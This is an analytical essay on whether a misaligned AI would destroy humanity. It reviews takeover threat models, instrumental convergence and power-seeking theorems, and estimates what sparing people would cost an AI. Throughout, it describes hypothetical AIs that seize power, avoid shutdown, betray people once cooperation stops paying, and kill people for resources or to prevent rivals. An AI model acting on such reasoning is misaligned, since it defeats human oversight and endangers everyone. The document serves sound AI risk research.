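# Would a Misaligned AI Have Reason to Destroy Humanity? Motives, Rival AIs and Other Civilisations

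## What the question is, and what counts as a motive

Some AI risk researchers expect that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on these risks, gave the best-known version of the argument. He wrote that the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but that they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The line appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

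In this remark, Yudkowsky (2008) was describing a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It already had molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) or an equally fast way to manufacture things, and it could rearrange the matter of the solar system unopposed. Such a rearrangement kills people unless the AI chooses it partly for how it affects people. Yudkowsky took the AI's power for granted, so the remark covers only what the AI would do with it.

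Taken literally, the claim about atoms is weak, because eight billion human bodies weigh something like 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. The more serious version is about the resources people need to live. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that human survival takes scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses, and gives the example of AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. In a later restatement, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted in order to answer it, Yudkowsky argued that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, because the AI forgoes whatever else it could have made of you. That loss may be tiny, but an AI that gives human survival no weight would still have no reason to accept it.

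### Four ways an AI could come to kill people

- It wants them dead for their deaths' own sake. Suppose developers train an AI on war games in which it scores by killing simulated soldiers, and dead soldiers, rather than the score, become what it is after. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers a cause of this general kind: people feature so prominently in training that an AI could end up with odd preferences about them. He thinks it unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.
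- It wants something they have or live on. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gives the sun as an example. An AI that encloses the sun to collect its whole output leaves the Earth to freeze, as Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out.
- It sees them as a threat. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares argues that the newcomer might endanger the first AI even if people by themselves could not.
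- It kills them as a side effect. In a scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI's fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people though not for factories, as a review on the site I'd Rather Be Writing recounts.

Only the war-game AI is hostile in the ordinary sense. One way to sort the cases is by whether the AI would be worse off if the people survived. The war-game AI would be, and so would the AI that fears a rival, unless the survivors could no longer build one. The AI that takes the sunlight would lose nothing if people found another way to keep warm, nor would the AI that overheats the planet if they found a way to keep cool. These last two have no motive to kill people, but they have a motive to do something that kills them and no motive to take the trouble to avoid killing them.

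Words such as "wants" and "fears" need not imply feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against speaking of AI "drives" for this reason. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people have a reason to do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Their reason is instrumental, meaning that the act helps with a further goal. In this report, a motive is any reason to act that the AI's goals give it, whether the act is the goal itself or only a means.

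### Goals, intelligence and shared means

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for itself and not as a means. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He was answering the natural objection that a mind clever enough to enclose the sun would be wise enough to see that it shouldn't. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An AI could have a great deal of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, computing decimals of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

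The thesis can be true even if there are moral truths. Perhaps a fully rational being would grasp them and act on them, but an AI could be superb at planning without having whatever further ability that requires. Its skill at planning is what makes it dangerous. Caplan, who is sceptical of the wider argument, accepts that AIs are not "automatically nice".

But the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not how likely training is to produce an AI with such a goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not mean it is easy to give an AI a chosen goal. Someone could fully accept the thesis and still think that AIs trained on human writing and corrected by human judges will usually care about people to some degree.

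Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same subgoals. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do more of it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, gets smarter, has better technology and controls more resources. An AI whose final goal is to compute the decimals of pi would therefore have reason, in many situations, to acquire matter and energy without limit and to remove threats to itself. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. The AI could cooperate with people for years because cooperation yielded the most decimals, then turn on them once it expected destroying them to yield more.

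The qualification "in many situations" is important because the strength of an instrumental reason depends on the balance of costs and benefits. Bostrom says that the presence of other powerful agents, or even the possibility of them, complicates the analysis in ways he could not work out. How widely the incentive to acquire resources applies is partly a mathematical question.

### Indifference and slight concern

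A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. These goals could vary widely, and much of the disagreement about extinction is over which ones to expect. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight. An AI with slight concern has a very small preference that people survive, enough to give up a tiny share of its resources to keep them alive.

Let *g* be what the AI gains by a course of action that kills people over the best alternative that spares them, and let *w* be the most it would give up to keep them alive, both as shares of everything it could eventually control. The AI spares people when *w* is greater than *g*. An indifferent AI has a *w* of zero, so any gain, even a trillionth, is enough for it to take the course that kills them. An AI with a *w* of one millionth would pass up a gain of one billionth to spare them. An AI that wants people dead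 has a negative *w*, and would give something up to kill them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made much the same point in a reply to Soares. He thinks *g* is so small that even a tiny preference, in either direction, would outweigh the resources, and he complained that Soares had not discussed whether AIs would have one. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that is truly indifferent. He also thinks that getting an AI to care about people a little, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values altogether. Christiano largely accepts the conclusion if *w* is exactly zero, but he doubts that *w* will be zero.

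Comparing *w* with *g* leaves out what exactly the AI cares about. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might preserve a version of humanity altered to suit its own preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Greenblatt counts changing someone into an extremely different person without informed consent as death. So an AI could care about "humans" as it conceives of them while everyone now alive dies in the sense that matters to them.

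Slight concern also protects people in some circumstances but not others. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small preference could be enough to stop an AI from killing people as a by-product of industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run industry on Earth and then in space. He doubts it would do much for people whose deaths would improve the AI's chances of seizing power. In that case *g* is no longer tiny, because the AI's prospect of controlling anything at all may depend on killing them.

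### Takeover, mass death and extinction

Writers on AI risk often treat three different outcomes as one. Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, though Greenblatt excludes cases in which they gain it by making deals with people and largely honouring those deals. Mass death means that a large fraction of humanity dies. Extinction means that everyone dies, and Greenblatt counts it only if the takeover causes it within 300 years.

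None of the three guarantees the next. AIs could hold all the power and leave people alive, as wards or with little thought for them. Mass death can also happen without takeover, since an AI could release a pandemic in a failed attempt to gain power. Even mass death on a huge scale may fall well short of extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, explains that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He and two colleagues concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.

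An AI that fears that people might build a rival has a reason to destroy chip factories, laboratories and perhaps cities. It has much less reason to hunt down the last people in fishing villages, who won't build a superintelligence. Fear of a rival is therefore a decent argument that an AI would cause mass death, but a weaker argument that it would cause extinction, unless killing everyone is easier than monitoring the survivors, as Soares believes. Waste heat gives an AI no reason to attack anyone, but it would kill everyone if it made the oceans boil.

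Vermeer's team disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios the team studied could happen by accident; the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and then keep operating without people. This finding is more relevant to an AI attacking a world that people still run than to one that has already won and is building industry across the planet with nobody to hide from. By Vermeer's figures, a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. An AI whose industry vented such gases as waste could therefore cause extinction without having any objective concerning people.

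Yudkowsky and Soares expect the three outcomes to happen together. On another page of the book's supplement, they write that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources, wiping out humanity. They don't claim certainty, and compare their title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would make extinction overwhelmingly likely.

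### Rivals as danger and as protection

The discussion so far has assumed a single AI. If there are several powerful AIs, conflict between them could make things worse for people who have no part in it. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI society as a whole gains almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but one AI at war with another might gain a much larger share of everything, and might take the resources people need to survive in order to do so. In the notation above, *g* is tiny for the AIs as a group but large for each one individually.

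Rivals could also restrain an attacker. An AI that expected another to punish it for killing people, or reward it for sparing them, would have a reason for restraint regardless of its own feelings about humanity. The rival need not be on Earth. Greenblatt mentions alien civilisations that might reward an AI for keeping people alive, and Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might take seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. Either kind of protection requires an outsider that cares what happens to people. A commenter on Soares's post remarked that several AIs might just as well divide the world among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

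### What the evidence can establish

Formal arguments show what follows if an AI has certain kinds of goals, but they cannot show that a real AI will have them. Cost estimates give rough figures for *g* but no information about *w*. Models of bargaining and competition can identify when two sides would fight even though both would prefer a deal, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about what each side can see, promise and enforce. Reasoning about aliens and simulators can at best produce a consideration that an AI ought to weigh, since nobody can check whether they exist.

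History has many examples of the strong meeting the weak. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects comparison classes of this sort because, on some accounts of forecasting, they are the best place to start. Freitas-Groff also grants that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

Experiments on present AI systems are the only direct observations of how AIs behave, and people disagree about how to interpret them. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares argued that an AI would behave helpfully in training whether it cared about the right things or about something else that happens to overlap with them. If so, good behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI cares about, and bad behaviour is more informative. That seems right, though failures in today's systems are also weak evidence about what a far more capable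 AI would want.

Expert estimates of the chance of extinction summarise the experts' judgement and add no new observations. Vermeer's team doubted that such forecasts were much use for making policy. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

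## Why an indifferent AI would take what people need

Any gain, however small, would be enough for an indifferent AI, so the argument that it would kill people for resources depends on whether it would gain anything by taking what they live on.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that an indifferent AI would take what people need. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), he argued that most highly capable AIs would have incentives to preserve themselves and their goals and to acquire resources. Bostrom refined this into his instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, and Soares applied it to human survival in 2023. Soares's 2025 book with Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in its example of an overheated Earth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still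 treats such harm, done without hostility, as the most important worry.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI has a goal that more resources would serve, however many it already has.
2. People, and the land, air and sunlight they depend on, are resources or stand on them.
3. The AI is able to take these things, and they yield more than they cost to collect.
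4. Nothing in its goals counts against taking them, and it has no better use for living people.
5. It does whatever best serves its goal.

More resources help with a surprising range of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A proof is finite, but the machine would be more likely to find one if it turned the Earth into computers. However, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources. The resource argument is strongest for open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the example of "maximize pleasure", in contrast to "have fun tonight".

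Two agents with compatible goals can still fight over the resources they need to achieve them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two would compete for energy if there were too little for both projects.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds around a hundred million joules of chemical energy. Burning that matter would provide about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and only once. An AI that planned to stay longer than ten days would therefore have more use for the land and the sunlight than for the plants.

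An AI that harvests the sun's energy could still take the biosphere's, because "it can just harvest both", as Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?*. This answers the common objection that the AI would go and mine asteroids because there is vastly more energy elsewhere. An oil company with one enormous field will still drill a small one if the small one makes a profit, though it may get to it later if it is short of rigs. The AI does have to weigh harvesting the biosphere against whatever else its machines could be doing, and the gain may be minute, but that wouldn't stop an indifferent AI.

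The argument assumes that the AI has no reason to hold back, which requires more than indifference to people. Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, pointed out that an indifferent AI might still find people useful for trade or science, or might be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. On trade, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

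### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares expressed the argument as a mathematical model. Its universe consists of regions, each in some state, and a single agent with a stock of resources, which include energy, matter, machines and techniques. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action for each one. The resources it commits to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by its final state and follows the plan with the highest total score.

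The agent is indifferent to a region if it scores every state the region could end up in the same. If people live in such a region, the agent's actions there can matter to it only through the resources it takes out.

The results depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need resources at the start but returns them all and produces something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. If a cheap lunch is available in the human region and needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one of the best plans includes it. The stronger theorem covers cases in which the proceeds let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Every best plan then takes something from the human region, because a plan that leaves the region alone can score no more than the best result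 available without its resources, and by assumption the agent can beat that.

A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Every best plan still takes from the region if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter to the agent. This is the earlier comparison between *w*, the AI's concern for people, and *g*, its gain.

The Bit Universe is a toy model simple enough to work through by hand. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, but that bit is then spent for good. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

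Suppose the agent cares about region A, which has four 0s. People live in region H, which has four bits in a pattern they like, 1010. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, its best plan is to burn two of the bits in A and use the energy to flip the other two to 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip all four in A, for a score of 4. No other plan scores as much, so the agent destroys the people's pattern.

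Now let A have a million 0s instead of four.

| What the agent does | Its score |
|---|---|
| Leaves H alone | 500,000 |
| Burns H, with free access | 500,002 |
| Burns H, after paying five units of energy to get in | 499,999 |
| Leaves H alone, and values the pattern 1010 as much as three 1s | 500,003 |

If entering H uses up nothing, the indifferent agent takes it, even though the gain is only one part in 250,000. An agent leaves H alone if entering uses up more than H yields, or if it values the pattern slightly more than the gain. The wealth of region A doesn't change the indifferent agent's choice, which is Soares's point about the sun. But the wealthier A is, the smaller the concern needed to save H is relative to that wealth. A preference worth three 1s would be enough, and that is tiny beside half a million.

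But caring about H isn't enough if the agent wants the wrong thing there. Suppose it wants H full of 1s, as it does with A. It will then turn nearly every bit in H into a 1 or burn it, and the pattern 1010 disappears either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people are not necessarily safe even from an agent that cares about the region they live in.

The general theorems guarantee less than the toy case suggests. They show only that the agent will do something productive in the human region, which could be as little as installing one solar panel in the Sahara. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region because every bit is equally easy to burn and every extra unit of energy is useful. On a real planet, whether the last inhabited valley would be worth clearing depends on the resources needed to clear it, which the theorems don't specify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge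 that their agent is more or less omniscient, that it is outside the world it acts on, and that the model handles other agents only by assuming it can predict what they will do. They say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. That seems right, and the model is useful mainly because it shows exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

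Benson-Tilsen and Soares fix the agent's goal and work out what the agent does. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues instead ask which actions are best for most goals. The philosopher David Thorstad explains their results in detail and critiques them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

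Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself. The average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has a lot of power, then, if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

Turner and colleagues use "most goals" to mean most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three states: switched off, sitting at a desk, or standing at a window. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

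The theorems generalise this. Suppose the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another. The first state then has at least as much power as the second under most shufflings. If a further condition on what the agent can reach by other routes also holds, moving to the first state is at least as likely to be the best choice. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, so most alternatives include a copy of its one future as well as other futures.

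The theorems concern keeping options open, not people or the biosphere, and they apply to agents that already act optimally for rewards that attach to states and add up over time. The resource argument depends on a further claim, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", which Turner and colleagues offered only as a conjecture.

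### Would an arbitrary goal call for more resources?

Gallow challenges the premise that more resources would serve the AI's goal. Gallow thinks Bostrom slides from the claim that resources would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI would probably pursue them. Gallow might well benefit from being a billionaire but is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more than the money.

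To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires. The model randomly assigns how much the AI likes each way the world could go, favouring none in advance and making each value independent of the others. For any two acts with different consequences, the AI is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If it has three or more options, it leans slightly towards those with more predictable results. In one example, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent instead of a third each. Across a series of decisions, Gallow finds biases towards preserving the AI's desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such. Gallow concludes that this supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

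The result depends heavily on how Gallow draws the desires. In one possible world, the AI uses up the biosphere to compute a trillion digits of pi; in another, it leaves the biosphere alone and computes half as many. An AI that wants digits of pi prefers the first world, but an AI with Gallow's random desires is equally likely to prefer either, because its desire for each world is drawn separately. Goals that rank worlds by how much of something they contain are extremely rare among all possible desires, but they are common among the things people ask machines to do, such as raising profits. Gallow therefore gives a good reason not to assume that an AI will want resources merely because we don't know its goals. The argument that an AI would take what people need still works if we have some other reason to think it wants more of something.

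Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly analyses one-off decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would require a series of them, and that Gallow's brief treatment of series does not contradict instrumental convergence. This reply is fair but incomplete, because Gallow explicitly denies that wanting more choices later is the same as wanting resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by deriving the direction of an AI's incentive without assuming how goals are distributed, but it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

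Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also starts from random goals but finds more truth in the thesis. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (assignments of probabilities to final outcomes) that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the set is larger in every direction, as it might be for an agent with more money, energy or computing power, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and would accept some small risk to get it. This is about as close as anyone has come to proving that resources are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney says the result is highly idealised, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities.

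When each option closes something off, there may be no fact about which one gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth does best by ruling out the fourth, which raises its chance of getting something it likes from 5/6 to certainty. An agent that likes only one outcome does best by making that outcome more likely, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which option an agent will choose unless we know which outcomes it likes.

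Tarsney thinks the uncertainty largely goes away when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the AI wants. The exceptions are AIs that already expect to do very well without such power and AIs that would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. The thesis may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where seizing power is risky and no agent gets close to absolute power. The resource argument therefore seems strongest for a single dominant AI, which is the case Soares has in mind.

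One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without leaving others with less. If friends are all too polite to object to each other's choice of pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. Sunlight is different, because a solar panel leaves none for the field beneath it. On this point, the argument about resources is stronger than the general argument about power.

### Would it take everything it could use?

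Sharadin (2024) argues that neither of the two accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal supports the conclusion that an AI would take what people need. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise the argument, whether an act promotes a goal depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and extreme accumulation generally does no more for a goal than moderate accumulation. If so, the AI would stop well before it needed the last of the resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for open-ended goals the extreme amount usually does do more. They add that finding a better means does not stop an agent from using a worse one as well. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other ways too. An AI that can do many things at once could likewise pursue its goal directly while also gathering resources. This reply seems good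 for open-ended goals, but not for a limited goal such as having fun tonight.

Thorstad mainly disputes the premise that nothing in the AI's goals counts against taking what people need. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but that is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, even with no risk of punishment, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AIs would ruin humanity because power is useful has to show that they would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it. Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' work doesn't show this. In their sense, an agent has more power if it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

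Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by counting shufflings. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shufflings in which the person prefers crime, without making them any more dangerous.

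A related objection replaces the off switch with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go in. Either they would, which gives us an easy way to make AIs safe, or sophisticated agents would regard Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what they would do. This objection seems to merit more weight than the others, because it undermines the theorems' use as a forecast without disputing the theorems themselves. It does not affect the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, which does not rely on counting goals. Thorstad argues against that model only in a longer, unpublished version of the paper.

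Tarsney's paper contains a partial reply. If we know nothing about an AI's attitude to seeking power, it is no more likely to be averse to it than attracted to it, and even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be worrying enough. Thorstad would say that we do know something, because people will train the AI on a vast amount of human writing, from which it will learn what people value. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The refusal shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but that is far from showing what a superintelligence would do with real power. Still, his objection raises the central issue, which is that the theorems treat an AI's goals as given or random, while real goals will come from training.

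### Does a capable AI have to be a maximiser?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, questions whether AIs will do whatever best serves their goals. No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the computation is intractable. Grace describes a range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees, and suggests that many useful AIs could be far less extreme than that machine. She calls these "weak pseudo-agents". One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", and reliably tidy a house without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. An AI that runs Walmart might plan and act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

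Grace also thinks buyers would prefer such systems. If maximisers tend to cause havoc whenever their goals are slightly off, they will do so on a small scale too, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An inconsistent AI also would not necessarily become a maximiser by correcting its inconsistencies. Grace gives the example of an AI with circular preferences that fixes one inconsistency it notices and ends up exactly as incoherent as before.

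Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI can respond to incentives without being perfectly rational. Planning is so flexible and useful that any generally intelligent system will probably do it, and a system that plans can work out how resources would help it. Even an AI that acted only from habit would have habits that training selected because they worked, and taking resources might be one of them. They add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, even though people are not maximisers either.

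The market has also moved towards agents since Grace described a possible future in which demand was mostly for systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues could refer to the crucial role of AI coding agents in building AI itself, which is evidence against the idea that companies would avoid agents. It is weaker evidence that those agents are maximisers, since an agent that works on a program for days can still stop when the program runs. The reply from planning shows that a weak pseudo-agent could be dangerous, but not that it would strip a planet for a gain of one part in 250,000. An AI that takes large, obvious opportunities and ignores tiny ones might leave people alone even if it didn't care about them at all.

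The theory therefore supports the claim that an AI will take what people live on if it consistently maximises an open-ended goal, gives human survival no weight, has no better use for living people, and would gain more from taking it than it would use up in doing so. Most of the critics' objections are about whether real AIs will meet these conditions. That depends on what training does to their goals, and none of these models includes training.

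## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

An AI spares people when *w*, its concern for them, is greater than *g*, its gain from a course of action that kills them. Nobody can measure *w* yet, but a few facts about the sun, the Earth and the expansion of the universe are enough for a rough estimate of *g*.

### Sunlight

The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with an area of π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius, about 6.4 million metres. At the Earth's distance from the sun, *d*, about 150 billion metres, the sun's light passes through a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is

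π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that enclosed the sun but left a gap for the Earth would lose that share of its energy income.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could enclose the sun by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of orbiting mirrors and generators. Six hours of the swarm's energy would launch fusion-powered probes at 80 percent of the speed of light to every galaxy within reach. Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth would make the launch about ten microseconds longer. These figures assume that the self-copying machines on the probes weigh only 30 grams, which may be optimistic. With 500-tonne machines, the paper's upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years and the gap would add less than three minutes.

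### The energy in living things

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of it in plants, according to *The Woody Planet*. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon, and a kilogram of it releases about 18 million joules when it burns. Burning the whole biosphere would therefore yield about 2 × 10²² joules. The sun emits that much energy in 50 microseconds, and the Earth receives that much sunlight in about 32 hours.

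The earlier estimate that the living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten days' worth of sunlight also appears in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where Soares gave it from memory and warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. The estimate is fairly accurate. Averaged over the world's land, plants store about 110 million joules per square metre. An average square metre of ground receives something like 16 million joules of sunlight a day, so the plants store about a week's worth. Forests hold close to 80 percent of all biomass on less than a third of the land, so a square metre of forest stores more like 25 days' worth, and a square metre of desert stores almost none.

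For an AI with the whole sun at its disposal, 2 × 10²² joules is trivial. It would matter more to an AI that was just starting out, because it is more than 30 years of humanity's present energy use. Soares argues that an early boost could speed up the AI's thinking, its engineering or its probes, and that the time saved would let it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss. The value of the boost therefore depends on how much that time is worth.

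### Delay

The universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are steadily passing out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. A signal sent a year later would reach about one light year less far. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost to a year's delay is

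3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives about one part in five billion. Both figures assume that the expansion will go on accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts, which Ord says is not settled science.

Probes are slower than light and don't get as far, so a year matters slightly more for them. The first two columns of results below come from Armstrong and Sandberg, with distances converted to light years. The last column uses the same reasoning as for light and gives an upper limit.

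| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest distance (light years) | Galaxies reached | Most that a year's delay could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 1 part in 2.7 billion |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 1 part in 3.2 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 1 part in 4.5 billion |

An AI's travel speed affects how many galaxies it can reach far more than leaving sooner does. If an AI could spend a thousand years improving its engines and go from 80 to 99 percent of light speed, it would reach five times as many galaxies and lose less than a millionth of them to the delay.

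Even so, the AI would lose far more from delay than from anything else involved in sparing people. If each of those 4.13 billion galaxies has about as many stars as the Milky Way, the AI can reach around 10²¹ stars. It would lose only one of them by leaving the sun alone for ever, but a month's delay would lose it about 15 billion, or 15 parts in a trillion.

Sparing people would delay an AI's growth mostly because of heat. Industry that released heat equal to one percent of the sunlight the Earth intercepts, or about 85 times humanity's present energy use, would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. An AI economy that started at today's size and doubled every month would reach that level in under seven months. It would then have to do the rest of its growing in space to keep the planet livable. If the move set it back by one doubling, the delay would be a month.

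Expanding from Mercury instead of the Earth looks feasible. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy to mine the planet and build more collectors. Each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, but the machines dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Even if the full 31 years counted as delay, an AI that did all its growing this way, without using the Earth's industry, would lose less than six billionths of what it could have reached.

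The value of time is also a reply to Soares's point about the biosphere. An AI that could already collect all the sunlight falling on the Earth would save about 32 hours by burning every living thing, which is worth less than one part in a trillion. The fuel could save a less advanced AI more time, but that AI's growth would also depend on how fast it could build machines, and burning forests would do little to speed that up.

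### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano, replying below Soares's post, guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. At Ord's rate, that is as much as it would gain from a head start of between five and a half years and two days. Christiano expected that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's development by "more like a month than a year". On the picture of AI progress he associates with MIRI, which he finds implausible, he put the delay at hours or days. So the people who expect the most explosive growth should also expect sparing humanity to delay an AI the least.

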